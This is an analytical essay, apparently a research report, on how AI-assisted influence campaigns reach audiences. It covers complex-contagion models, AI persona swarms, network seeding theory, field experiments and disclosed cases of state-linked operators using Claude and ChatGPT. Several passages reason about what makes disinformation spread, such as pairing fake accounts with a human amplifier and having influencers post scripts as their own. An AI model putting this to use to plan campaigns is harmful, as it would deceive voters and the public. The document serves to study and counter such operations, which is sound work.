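Suppose a large account has 10,000 followers, and each needs two sources before adopting some behaviour. The account's post alone converts none of them. If 30% of the followers also see a fake second account that seems independent, 3,000 people adopt the behaviour. The two accounts are complements here, since neither would have converted anyone by itself.

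They don't remain complements if the crowd grows. Let *m* be the number of fake accounts, and suppose each one independently reaches a fraction *r* of the followers. With the large account's post, a follower needs to see at least one fake account, which has probability

1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*

Without the large account's post, a follower needs to see at least two fake accounts. The post therefore changes the outcome only for followers who saw exactly one.

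| Fake accounts | Followers each one reaches | Adopters with the large account | Adopters without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 5,100 | 900 |
| 10 | 30% | 9,718 | 8,507 |
| 10 | 1% | 956 | 43 |
| 100 | 1% | 6,340 | 2,642 |

Fake accounts rarely reach as much as 30% of an audience, so the low-reach rows are more realistic. With ten fake accounts that each reach 1%, the large account multiplies the number of adopters by about 22. A campaign would hardly need the large account if its ten fake accounts each reached 30%. Complex contagion thus gives a campaign with little reach of its own a further reason to seek a human amplifier.

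The example also assumes strict thresholds. Suppose instead that 5% of people adopt after one source, as in Eckles and colleagues' simulations. The large account now gets 500 adopters by itself. How much one fake account that reaches 30% of followers adds depends on how strongly people respond to a second source:

- If everyone adopts after two sources, the fake account adds 2,850 people.
- If 25% adopt after two, it adds 600.
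- If the second source simply has its own independent 5% chance, it adds about 143.

The middle figure is probably close to the upper limit of what real data support. Eckles and colleagues collected adoption rates from several earlier studies and found that one more adopting contact beyond the first always raised the rate by less than a factor of five. Those contacts were mostly real, so a fake crowd that people only half trust should have a smaller effect.

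Real followers can also act as the second source. If each of the 500 early adopters has ten friends among the other followers, up to 5,000 people have a second source they know personally. A popular account with a close-knit audience may therefore not need fake accounts.

### Synthetic consensus

The more ambitious claim is that a crowd of AI accounts could become so large and convincing that it needs no celebrity. The best-known case for this is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in Science. An AI swarm is a set of AI-run personas that coordinate with one another and adapt to responses. According to the article, each persona also keeps a lasting identity and memory, and the swarm needs little human oversight and can work across platforms.

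Older bots tended to post near-identical text, which made them easier to detect. A swarm could vary its tone and arguments to suit each community, and its members could like one another's posts. People in different groups might then all believe that most others agree. This false impression, produced by accounts that only seem independent, is called synthetic consensus. Schroeder and colleagues argued that people update their opinions based more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence, and might then repeat the view themselves. Crowds often make better judgements than experts, but only if their members judge independently, and a thousand personas run by one operator contribute only one judgement.

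Several parts of this argument have evidence. In laboratory studies, language models have written persuasive text and shifted deep-seated beliefs, and people rated some AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones. Agents have since coordinated at large scale in the autonomous Chinese and Iranian campaigns that The New York Times described in September 2026. But the effect on public opinion is still a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues called their routes to harm "conditional claims" and expected them to depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts. Their article doesn't include an experiment in which a swarm changes what people believe the majority thinks.

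For a swarm to have that effect, people must see its accounts, take them to be independent, and care what they think.

#### Being seen

Russia's Internet Research Agency ran many fake accounts on Twitter in 2016. According to Schroeder and colleagues, just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. A few people had more than enough sources to meet a threshold, while most had hardly any. Schroeder and colleagues warned against calling the operation a simple failure, since it also aimed to spread distrust, and they think AI can remove some of the limits on human-run campaigns. However, producing posts faster doesn't by itself ensure that the other 99% of users see them.

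Operators can fake an audience more easily than they can attract a real one. In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that Russian bots were inflating the view counts of the fake celebrity videos on X. According to Meduza's summary of the findings, *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), a video could get up to 200,000 views in its first hour, after which the count stopped rising. The posts received almost no likes or reposts.

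A real audience would be unlikely to arrive in such numbers and then vanish all at once. The inflated view count could be aimed at users, the recommender system or whoever pays for the campaign, and outsiders can't easily tell which. It is weak evidence of consensus to those who see it, because a view doesn't imply agreement. Such inflation also makes raw view counts an unreliable measure of reach for researchers.

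Fake likes and comments could be more persuasive, and they are plentiful. StratCom COE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Riga, tests how well platforms resist commercial manipulation. Its largest test so far covered seven platforms, where more than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 units of engagement. On average, platforms removed just over half of the accounts the centre identified, the highest rate it had recorded. It still found manipulation cheap and easy to buy. These results don't show that real people noticed the engagement or changed their minds because of it.

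#### Seeming independent

Mønsted and colleagues' bots fairly clearly passed as separate people, and language models can write far more convincing personas than the simple programs of 2014. But better personas may not be enough if users become more suspicious of everyone. Schroeder and colleagues describe growing public scepticism towards unverified content, and expect trust to fall further as people realise how much of what they read comes from AI.

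Suspicion would raise the number of accounts that a swarm needs. As a crude illustration, suppose a user gives each unknown account a tenth of the weight of a friend, so that ten accounts equal one friend. AI makes it easy to create ten accounts, but the user still has to come across all ten. If each independently reaches 1% of users, practically nobody will see them all. They could all comment under a popular post, but then they would depend on that post for their audience.

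Users who suspect strangers of being fake will also discount genuine ones, so real grassroots movements would find it harder to convince people that they have support.

#### Mattering to the target

Centola and Macy give several reasons why people need more than one source, and strangers meet some of these needs better than others. Ten unknown accounts might make an invented scandal seem more credible, because people may think that so many can't all have made it up. They are less useful for making an act seem legitimate, which often depends on close friends. They are no use for an act that needs other people to turn up, unless the target believes those people will. Fake accounts should therefore be better at getting a story repeated than at getting people to protest or change their vote.

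This gap might narrow with time, since a persona that has spent a year in a fishing group is no longer quite a stranger to its members. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to embed themselves in communities over long periods, and suggest that they could work from the edges of a network, where mobilisation often begins, rather than from its centre. If that happened, it would count against version (b) of the claim, that high-reach humans are the main way past the distribution limit. So far this is a prediction, and supporting it would require evidence that members of such groups treat the personas as peers.

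### A crowd for the amplifier

Fake accounts can try to influence the public indirectly, by convincing someone with a large following that a story is already popular.

Bots did something like this on Twitter well before language models could write convincing posts. Chengcheng Shao and colleagues, in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2018), analysed 14 million tweets that linked to 400,000 articles in 2016 and 2017. They found that bots were especially active in the first moments after an article from an unreliable source appeared, before it went viral. The bots also tended to mention or reply to users with many followers. This pattern suggests that the bots' operators wanted those users to share the articles, but it doesn't show how often a mention led someone to share one.

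If amplifiers have thresholds too, flooding a platform with posts can raise the chance of meeting those thresholds by a larger factor than the increase in posts. Suppose a podcaster will discuss a story only after seeing it from at least two accounts that seem independent, and sees an average of 0.1 of the campaign's posts. If sightings are independent, the chance of seeing at least two is about 0.5%. With ten times as many posts, the chance is 26%, more than fifty times as high. For a podcaster who needs only one source, the same increase raises the chance from about 10% to 63%.

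Increasing volume therefore helps proportionally more when amplifiers want confirmation. This assumes that the podcaster has attention to spare and doesn't notice that the accounts are connected. It also assumes that confirmation is a matter of counting accounts, which isn't true of a journalist who confirms a story by phoning a named witness, however many personas repeat it.

Swarms could make famous people even more important. Schroeder and colleagues predict that if AI posts flood people's feeds, users and ranking software may both fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame as signs of trustworthiness. Attention would then concentrate on celebrities, politicians and big brands, while ordinary users would find it harder to be heard. Fake accounts would also lose influence, so a campaign would have more reason to recruit someone famous.

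## Does it matter where a message is planted?

Seeding is the choice of the first people or accounts to carry a message. An operator who can recruit only ten people would presumably want well-connected ones. Network research suggests that this is sometimes the right choice, but that ten people picked at random sometimes do almost as well. If picking at random always worked well enough, an operator with thousands of cheap AI accounts could plant the message everywhere instead of choosing where to start.

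### Choosing the best seeds

Computer scientists call the careful approach influence maximisation. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003) took up the problem from earlier work on marketing in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*. Given a map of a network and a number of seeds, *k*, the task is to find the *k* people who would set off the most adoptions in total. Checking every combination is impractical, because there are more than 10³³ ways to choose ten people from their test network of 10,748. The problem is also NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the best answer.

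They used a greedy algorithm instead. It first picks the person who would produce the largest expected cascade, then keeps adding whoever would increase the total most until the budget runs out. They estimated the size of each cascade by simulating it 10,000 times.

This greedy algorithm is guaranteed to achieve at least about 63% of the best possible spread, provided that seeds have diminishing returns. Each new seed must add less the more seeds there already are, because the earlier ones have reached some of the same people. Suppose the ten best seeds would together reach 1,000 people. At least one of them must reach 100 or more alone, and the algorithm's first pick does at least as well, so it is at most 900 short. Adding all ten ideal seeds would close that gap, so at least one of them would close a tenth of it or more, and the second pick does at least as well. Each pick therefore leaves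 at most 90% of the remaining gap. After ten picks, the shortfall is at most 0.9¹⁰ of the 1,000, or about 35%. With *k* seeds, the maximum shortfall is (1 − 1/*k*)^*k*, which rises towards 1/*e*, about 37%, as *k* grows, leaving at least about 63%.

Kempe and colleagues proved that the returns from adding seeds diminish under simple contagion and under a threshold model in which each person's threshold is random. They don't always diminish if everyone has the same fixed threshold, such as half of their contacts. A second seed can then add far more spread than the first, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee any useful fraction of the best spread unless P = NP.

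The test network linked physicists who had written papers together. In the random-threshold model, the greedy algorithm beat choosing the best-connected physicists by about 18%, because many of those physicists were close to one another in the network and their audiences overlapped. In another test, each shared paper gave a physicist a 10% chance of converting a co-author. One good seed then reached almost a quarter of the network, and using the best-connected physicists as further seeds added almost nothing. With more than 12 seeds, choosing physicists at random worked better than choosing the best-connected ones.

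### A few more random seeds

The greedy algorithm needs a map of the whole network and the chance that each link passes the message on. In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018) cite an estimate that surveying the networks of 120 Indian villages would cost about $190,000 and take over eight months. They ask how many extra seeds random selection would need to match the best seeds that such a map could identify.

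Suppose 30% of people are positioned so that a message planted with any one of them would spread widely. One person chosen at random falls outside that group 70% of the time, but ten people chosen at random all fall outside it with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Using a map of the network to choose the ten could therefore raise the chance of wide spread by at most about 3 percentage points.

Even in a network with a hub, a few random seeds can do almost as well as seeding the hub. In a large star-shaped network, one central person knows everybody, and the others know only the centre. If each person who hears the news has a 50% chance of telling each contact, seeding the centre informs about half the network. One random seed almost certainly lands on the edge and tells the centre half the time, so it informs about a quarter of the network on average. With six random seeds, the chance that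 at least one tells the centre is 1 − 0.5⁶, so they do about 98% as well as seeding the centre. Nobody has to find the hub, because it has many neighbours who can pass the news to it.

The main theorem covers large random networks in which people have *d* contacts on average and pass the news to each with probability *c*. The product *cd* plays the same role as R, the reproduction number in the branching model. If *cd* is above 1, random seeding with a few extra seeds matches an "omniscient" planner who knows in advance who will talk to whom. In a simulated network of 1,000 people with a *cd* of 1.5, seven random seeds did at least 95% as well as five chosen by the omniscient planner. In a real part of Facebook's network with nearly 4,000 people, ten random seeds beat eleven chosen for their central positions.

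If *cd* is 1 or less, even the omniscient planner reaches a fraction of the network that shrinks towards zero as the network grows. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) conclude that either a few more random seeds can beat optimal seeding, or optimal seeding itself doesn't spread far.

Most online posts seem to belong in the second half, since the Twitter and Yahoo cascades implied an R between about 0.1 and 0.3. With R that low, it takes thousands of ordinary seeds to match one large account. *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) also notes that the result favouring random seeds applies only to cascades that reach a substantial fraction of the network. A false story that reaches 2 million people in a country of 300 million may fail by that standard, but its operator would probably consider it a success.

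The star example also relies on news travelling in both directions. On X, a singer's followers see the singer's posts, but the singer doesn't see theirs unless the singer follows them back or looks at replies. If news in the star travelled only from the centre outwards, six random seeds at the edge would inform nobody else. Akbarpour and colleagues extended their theorem to one-way links, but only for a network where all links are equally likely and there are no celebrities. They also proved a version for networks with enormous hubs, which can work even when people rarely pass news on, but it assumes two-way links. Neither version covers an account with a million followers that follows only 50 people.

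### When random seeds fail

A message planted with randomly chosen people, or "random seeds", needs time to reach the centre of a network. In simulations on Indian village networks, Akbarpour and colleagues found that random seeding needed up to 15 extra seeds to match central seeding when news had only one or two rounds to spread, and fewer than nine when it had three or more. A forged document released on the eve of an election might have only a few rounds to spread.

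Placement matters more for complex contagion. In the earlier circle of 1,000 people, where everyone needs two adopting contacts, two adjacent seeds convert everyone. Two random seeds convert nobody unless they are within four places of each other, which happens about 0.8% of the time. Even with ten random seeds, the chance that any two are close enough is only about 31%.

Less artificial simulations show a smaller gap. In *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017), when people needed several contacts to act first, choosing seeds by network structure achieved around 80% of the best possible spread, compared with about 50% for random seeding. When people needed a very large share of their contacts to act first, a few seeds achieved little wherever they were. Akbarpour and colleagues note that random seeding may do well if enough people need only one source.

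Complex contagion doesn't always favour hubs. Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence “Paradox”*, argue that targeting the best-connected people works less well in networks where ties are heavily concentrated on them, especially for behaviours that need a lot of reinforcement. If most people's ties lead to the same few hubs, they have few ties to one another, so they have few other contacts to reinforce what they hear from a hub. A celebrity's followers are in much the same position if they don't know each other.

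### What happened in villages

Experiments in villages have tested these ideas on real behaviour. In *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019) tried to find good seeds without mapping the network by asking villagers who was good at spreading news. In each of 213 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka, they told three or five households about a raffle that anyone could enter with a free phone call. They used random households as seeds in a third of the villages, respected elders in another third, and people whom neighbours had named as good gossips in the rest. The villages with random seeds produced 8.1 calls on average, those with elders 6.9, and those with gossips 11.7.

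A second experiment covered 521 villages in Haryana and used a more important message. Six people in each village received reminders for a year to tell others about monthly vaccination camps. In villages where the six were chosen at random, an average of 18.11 children got at least one shot at each camp. Where the six had been nominated as gossips, the average was 23, or 27% more. For most vaccines, the study found no clear advantage in using people nominated as trustworthy over people chosen at random.

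So careful choice helped, which appears to contradict the theorem. Banerjee and colleagues argued that its conditions were implausible in their villages. The raffle results are also consistent with the theorem's second half, because a dozen calls from a village of nearly 200 households means the message did not spread widely. Using five seeds instead of three made no significant difference, so in this case adding two seeds was a poor substitute for choosing good ones. Network position may not fully explain why gossips did well. When the researchers accounted for how central the seeds were, most of the gossips' advantage remained, though the estimate became less precise. Villagers may have known who was talkative or persuasive, which a map of friendships does not show.

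*Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) studied a behaviour that is harder to spread. Government advisers trained two farmers in each of 200 Malawian villages in pit planting, a way of growing maize in shallow holes that keep the soil moist. In a quarter of the villages, the advisers chose the farmers as usual. In the others, the researchers chose the pairs that would do best in simulations of complex contagion, simple contagion, or complex contagion with physical distance standing in for friendship. Both farmers in the complex-contagion pairs were usually central, whereas the simple-contagion pairs usually had one central farmer and one on the edge of the network.

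After three years, at least one untrained farmer had adopted pit planting in 85% of the complex-contagion villages, 73% of the simple-contagion villages, 73% of the distance villages, and 54% of the villages where advisers chose whom to train. Total adoption stayed low, at about 11% in the complex-contagion villages and 7.5% in the advisers' villages, a difference that wasn't statistically significant by then. Farmers who knew both trained farmers were more likely to adopt than those who knew one, which suggests complex contagion. But Beaman and colleagues said it was hard to rule out other reasons why central pairs did better, and the gap between the complex and simple villages could be chance. The experiment also had no villages where the trained farmers were chosen at random or where extra farmers were trained, so it doesn't directly test the claim that training a few more would have been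 enough.

The Honduran experiment comes closest to such a test, because it varied both the number of seeds and how the researchers chose them. Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, worked with 24,702 people in 176 villages. They offered a 22-month course of home visits about maternal and child health to one of eight percentages of each village's households, ranging from 0% to 100%. They chose the households either at random or by picking a random household and then visiting one of its friends instead. The second method tends to reach people with more connections, because they appear on more people's lists of friends. It also avoids picking a cluster of popular people who all know each other.

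Two years after the first survey, the researchers measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitudes and practices. Visiting friends was detectably more efficient for 34 of them, reducing the share of households that needed visits by 7.4% on average. The advantage was greatest when the researchers visited only 5% or 10% of households, and knowledge spread more readily than practices. The savings are modest, so someone who could add households cheaply might reasonably not bother with the friend method. *Influence maximization under limited network information* (2022) extends the method by seeding only the best-connected of the friends, which mostly beat the alternatives in simulations.

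### Reach and endorsement

*Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2023) included people with much larger audiences than these villagers. For a vaccination campaign on Indonesian Twitter in 2015 and 2016, the researchers recruited 37 celebrities and nine organisations, with more than 11 million followers in total, and 1,032 ordinary users, mostly students. All of them let the researchers post from their accounts.

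A celebrity might help a message because many people see it (reach) or because people respond to the celebrity's name (endorsement). The researchers could separate the two because Twitter showed who wrote a retweeted message and who had most recently passed it on, but nobody in between. Suppose a celebrity retweets a student's post and a fan retweets it again. The fan's friend sees only the names of the student and the fan. If the celebrity posts the same message directly and the fan retweets it, the friend sees the celebrity's name. The researchers randomly chose whether the celebrity retweeted a message or posted it directly. Seeing the celebrity's name increased likes and retweets by 72%.

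The celebrities' followers liked and retweeted posts in the celebrity's name three times as often as posts by ordinary users that the celebrity retweeted. The celebrities hadn't written either kind, since all the text came from a bank of messages that the health ministry had approved. An operator would therefore get much more engagement by having an influencer post its script as their own than by having them reshare a post from an unknown account, and a language model can write the script.

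Reach still looks like the larger advantage. The average celebrity had 262,647 followers and the average ordinary participant had 511, a ratio of about 500 to 1. The comparison is rough because the researchers didn't randomise follower counts, but the factor of 500 could be far off and still be larger than a factor of 1.72 or 3.

The campaign's effects outside Twitter were smaller. Alatas and colleagues surveyed 2,441 followers by phone. About 15 extra campaign posts in someone's feed made them 21% more likely to recognise the hashtag and 4% more likely to know that Indonesia makes its own vaccines, but didn't improve the three other kinds of knowledge tested. The survey found no effect on followers' own vaccination decisions, though it was too small to rule one out.

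### Cheap posts and connected seeds

The argument that extra random seeds can replace careful choice rests on a theorem in which the seeds are existing members of the network, with an average person's contacts. A new fake account has almost no contacts, unlike a random villager, who has friends who listen. So even if AI makes accounts nearly free, an operator who creates 10,000 of them can't count on the theorem as a reason to ignore influencers.

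The table uses the same calculation as before to show the chance that at least one seed sets off wide spread.

| Chance that one seed is well placed | 10 seeds | 100 seeds | 10,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The top row describes real people in a network where messages spread easily. New fake accounts belong near the bottom, where an operator needs an enormous number of accounts to spread a message or can't spread it at all. Being able to post easily therefore doesn't make a message easy to seed. This is an inference from the theorem's assumptions, and none of the experiments above was designed to test it.

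In Indonesia, the researchers had students, chosen at random, retweet some of the campaign's posts to see whether a higher retweet count would attract more sharing. Adding one, five, ten or fifteen retweets made no difference. The students had around 500 followers each, so the same number of retweets from empty accounts would be unlikely to do better. But fifteen is a small number, and Twitter then showed posts strictly in chronological order. The result might differ on a feed that ranks posts by engagement and shows them to people who don't follow the author.

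The best evidence against the inference is that fake accounts can acquire followers. The bots in the 2014 hashtag experiment had roughly 640 followers each, more than the Indonesian students had, and some of those followers retweeted them. For a simple message, such accounts may be as good as random people. An operator has to pay to win the followers, but AI may make that cheaper too by keeping thousands of personas active and talkative for months. An account can also reach an existing audience by replying under a popular post or joining a group.

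The accounts could instead recruit real people as seeds. If 1 in 1,000 strangers agrees to pass a story on, 10,000 private messages produce ten seeds with real friends. In the example where 30% of people are well placed, ten seeds are enough to start wide spread 97% of the time. But in the earlier resharing example, where R was 0.5, matching one account with a million followers took 10,000 ordinary users. Recruiting that many would take 10 million messages. Recruits may also do less than they agreed to. In Malawi, the trained farmers were personally introduced to the technique and promised a small gift for using it, but only 30% of them tried it in the first year.

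## How far have AI-assisted influence operations reached?

The seeding calculations suggested that an operator with 10,000 cheap accounts may still be unable to spread a message. Case studies of real campaigns are mostly consistent with this. They describe a lot of AI-made content that few people outside the campaign noticed. Human amplifiers being the bottleneck would explain this, but so would other factors.

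### Reach before generative AI

Human-written propaganda also often reached few people. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users and examined the posts that could have appeared in their feeds in 2016. In the last month of the presidential campaign, the average user could have seen about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 35 from US politicians and 106 from national news media.

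The average overstates what most people saw, because 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. If the same was true in that last month, then out of every 100 users, who together received 400 Russian posts a day, one would have received 280 and the other 99 little more than one each. Exposure was also highest among strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for the candidate the campaign favoured.

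An AI campaign that reaches few people therefore isn't doing unusually badly. Factors other than reach can also limit a campaign, since Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

### What AI changed in production

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia that began using generative AI. The tools helped the site produce more disinformation, and the range of its content shifted at the same time. In a survey experiment comparing articles from before and after the change, the AI-assisted articles were still persuasive.

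The site produced more without an obvious loss of quality. But this is a before-and-after comparison of a single site, and its operators may have changed other things at the same time. Like most experiments on AI propaganda, this one measured persuasion rather than reach, so it can't show whether the site's real audience grew too.

In nine case studies of AI-assisted influence operations for Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy mostly found poor grammar, watermarked profile pictures and stiff synthetic presenters, although researchers had expected AI to make such operations more sophisticated. CopyCop, a Russian network that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, sometimes published its AI prompts in its articles by mistake. Based on likes, comments and similar measures, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded that these campaigns still had a limited ability to reach real audiences.

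The two findings are compatible. A clumsy article can persuade someone who reads it to the end, particularly if the articles it replaced were clumsy too. But large accounts have a reason not to share sloppy material, so Graphika's cases can't show whether the operations lacked amplifiers or lacked material worth amplifying.

### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides the most detailed recent set of cases, covering activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A model developer can see propagandists planning a campaign and drafting its material, sometimes before they publish anything. Once a campaign is live, Anthropic has to rely on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies. Anthropic rated eight of its nine influence cases on the Breakout Scale.

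| Operator | Main uses of Claude | Distribution | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts, forged government documents | FM radio station, Telegram channels, local news outlets | Four |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Original and rewritten news articles | About 70 fake news sites, 70 matching X accounts, over 250 commenting accounts | Two |
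| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, targeting Malaysia | Voter targeting, software to run fake accounts, rewritten news, false dossiers | About 1,000 fake X accounts, a fake news site | Two |
| Individuals producing content for Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | RT, Sputnik, RIA Novosti, Telegram channels | None given |
| Three Iranian state-aligned propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, manuals, personas, translated content | Over 100 channels on Iranian platforms, plus foreign social media | Three |
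| One operator in Bangladesh, supporting the Awami League party | Batches of invented headlines and stories | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok videos | Three |
| People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonation of a real activist, profiles of people in Iran, synthetic spokespeople | The group's television and radio outlets, Instagram, Telegram, X | Two |
| One operator in Kenya | Political tweets in batches of 50 | Fake accounts on one platform | One |
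| Operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Reports for a fake charity, UN testimony, files on politicians and journalists | About 300 fake influencer accounts on several platforms | Three |

LKM's network is the clearest example of an operation that produced a lot of content but drew little audience. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, often rewriting the same story with opposite political slants for different readers. On one day in September 2025, its sites posted nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. The commenting accounts then promoted the sites on X. Anthropic found little observable engagement with most of the content it identified, and no sign that the content spread beyond the network's own accounts.

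The Malaysian platform had plenty of accounts as well as content. Its operators made about 1,000 fake accounts look real before using them, and loaded millions of voter records to target each of the country's 222 parliamentary constituencies. They could also set how many artificial views each target got, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account. The operators' dashboard recorded figures in the millions for a senior official, but Anthropic couldn't verify them. Even if accurate, they would mostly show how well the platform could inflate counts.

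In the highest-rated operation, an operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce material for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcast it every day. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017, according to an investigation that Anthropic cites. The operation also got material onto the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists, and local news outlets carried some of the content.

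Across the nine cases, Anthropic found the widest authentic reach where state media outlets distributed the content, through FM, satellite and shortwave radio and global television. People working for these outlets used Claude much as a newsroom uses a sub-editor. One employee produced captions and voiceover scripts, at least some of which went on air in Russia. But not every item from a large outlet reached a large audience. A post on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel that matched Claude's output got about 2,000 views.

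The categories only roughly indicate audience size. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those accounts' audiences. It put the MEK operation in Category Two, although the group has its own satellite broadcasts. A campaign can therefore score higher than one with more viewers, and the average of the eight ratings would be a poor measure of typical reach.

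### Low scores at OpenAI, then two high ones

OpenAI initially reported similar results. None of the five operations it disclosed in May 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two campaigns that probably originated in China. One blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI found no meaningful breakout by the data-centre campaign and rated the other Category One.

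The same June report describes fake X accounts, connected to the tariff campaign, that falsely claimed someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI found no evidence that authentic high-reach accounts amplified this claim, but the posts making it didn't appear to contain text from OpenAI's models. Many of the accounts were also new and had few or no followers. The claim didn't spread without an amplifier, but nobody can tell from this case whether a better-made claim from established accounts would have.

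The operators seem to have regarded distribution as a problem and considered more than one way to solve it. In the data-centre campaign, they used ChatGPT to write messages to a YouTuber, hoping to get a former Chinese police officer to criticise the United States. In one of their work reports, they examined how Facebook's groups, advertising tools and recommender system could help them reach new people.

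An August case got slightly further. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community that published an index of countries' sovereignty favoring Russia. In a sample of 36 articles attributed to its experts, 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. The operation's social media posts typically got few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

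*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI rated a Russian operation 5 and an Iranian one 4, the first it had considered high-impact. These operations are the strongest evidence in the companies' reports that human amplifiers matter, and AI played quite different roles in the two.

#### The Russian operation

The operation's widest reach seems to have begun with a hoax in Peru. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operatives said they had posed as a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place. A Polish report on it then led a far-right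 member of the European Parliament to suggest banning entry to people who said they supported Bandera.

Real people passed the story along at every step, from the school to the politician, and nothing in this account required a flood of posts. The operatives mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work. They also ran a supposed think tank whose local staff wrote much of its research themselves, apparently without knowing they were working for Russians. The case is therefore good evidence that human amplifiers can carry a false story a long way, but it shows little about what happens to mass-produced AI content.

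Other parts of the operation did use AI fakes. In Bolivia, it released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The government denied it. Johnson describes denials and fact-checks like this one as signs that the operation had reached mainstream audiences. They show that officials or journalists noticed a claim, but an official may respond quickly to a dangerous rumour that few people have heard.

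The operatives' own reports also call for caution. OpenAI found that they had taken credit for some events they didn't cause, as one would expect from people reporting their achievements to a boss.

#### The Iranian operation

The Iranian campaign, which OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines", allows a fairer comparison because the same operators tried two routes to an audience. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors. They also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian.

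Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the comments got relatively few likes, views or replies. But about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, though one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

AI seems to have helped this operation persuade human amplifiers. Darren Linvill told NPR that AI gave the operators language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years ago. In the earlier model of a campaign, this means that each article is more likely to be picked up, not just that there are more articles.

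The comparison has two weaknesses. Not every outlet chose to publish the articles. One of the fake authors posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts in advance. More importantly, the planted articles could have had far fewer readers than the outlets' follower counts suggest. Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

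OpenAI found the same general pattern among the campaigns it had investigated. Those that placed stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. This supports version (b) of the claim, that high-reach humans are the main way past the distribution limit. However, operators who can place stories in the press may also be more skilled in other ways. The Russian campaign in Latin America may even share an organisation with Anthropic's highest-rated case, the radio operation. Anthropic linked the radio operation to Politology, a successor to Wagner's influence branch, and OpenAI found evidence connecting Politology to the Latin American campaign.

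### From low engagement to a bottleneck

The case studies partly support the usual inference that amplifiers are the bottleneck, but they have gaps at each step. The reasoning is that most AI campaigns get almost no engagement, while the few that reach established outlets do better.

Most posts reach few people, whoever writes them. Of the billion Twitter cascades described earlier, only about 1 in 4,000 reached 100 people. If LKM's 8,913 articles had each been posted once and been as popular as those links, about two would be expected to reach that size, with roughly an 11% chance that none would. The network's poor results therefore don't require a special explanation, such as readers being able to tell that AI wrote the articles. They also don't show that such a network couldn't reach more people, since at the same success rate, ten times as many articles would be expected to produce about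 22 cascades of that size.

#### Campaigns cut short

Companies often report on operations they have just shut down, so a persona that needs a year to win trust will look like a failure if the company stops it after three months. Anthropic says it disrupted several operations, including LKM's, before they could build an audience.

This excuse only partly applies to LKM. The network was publishing in September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards, so LKM had at least eleven weeks to find readers. Publishing at volume didn't bring it quick success, though it might have worked given more time.

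#### Missing successes

The campaigns that investigators find may not be typical. Suppose 10 of 100 campaigns reach large audiences. If investigators find half of the 90 failures but only one of the successes, because successful operators hide better, they will report 45 failures and 1 success. The success rate will appear to be about 2% instead of 10%.

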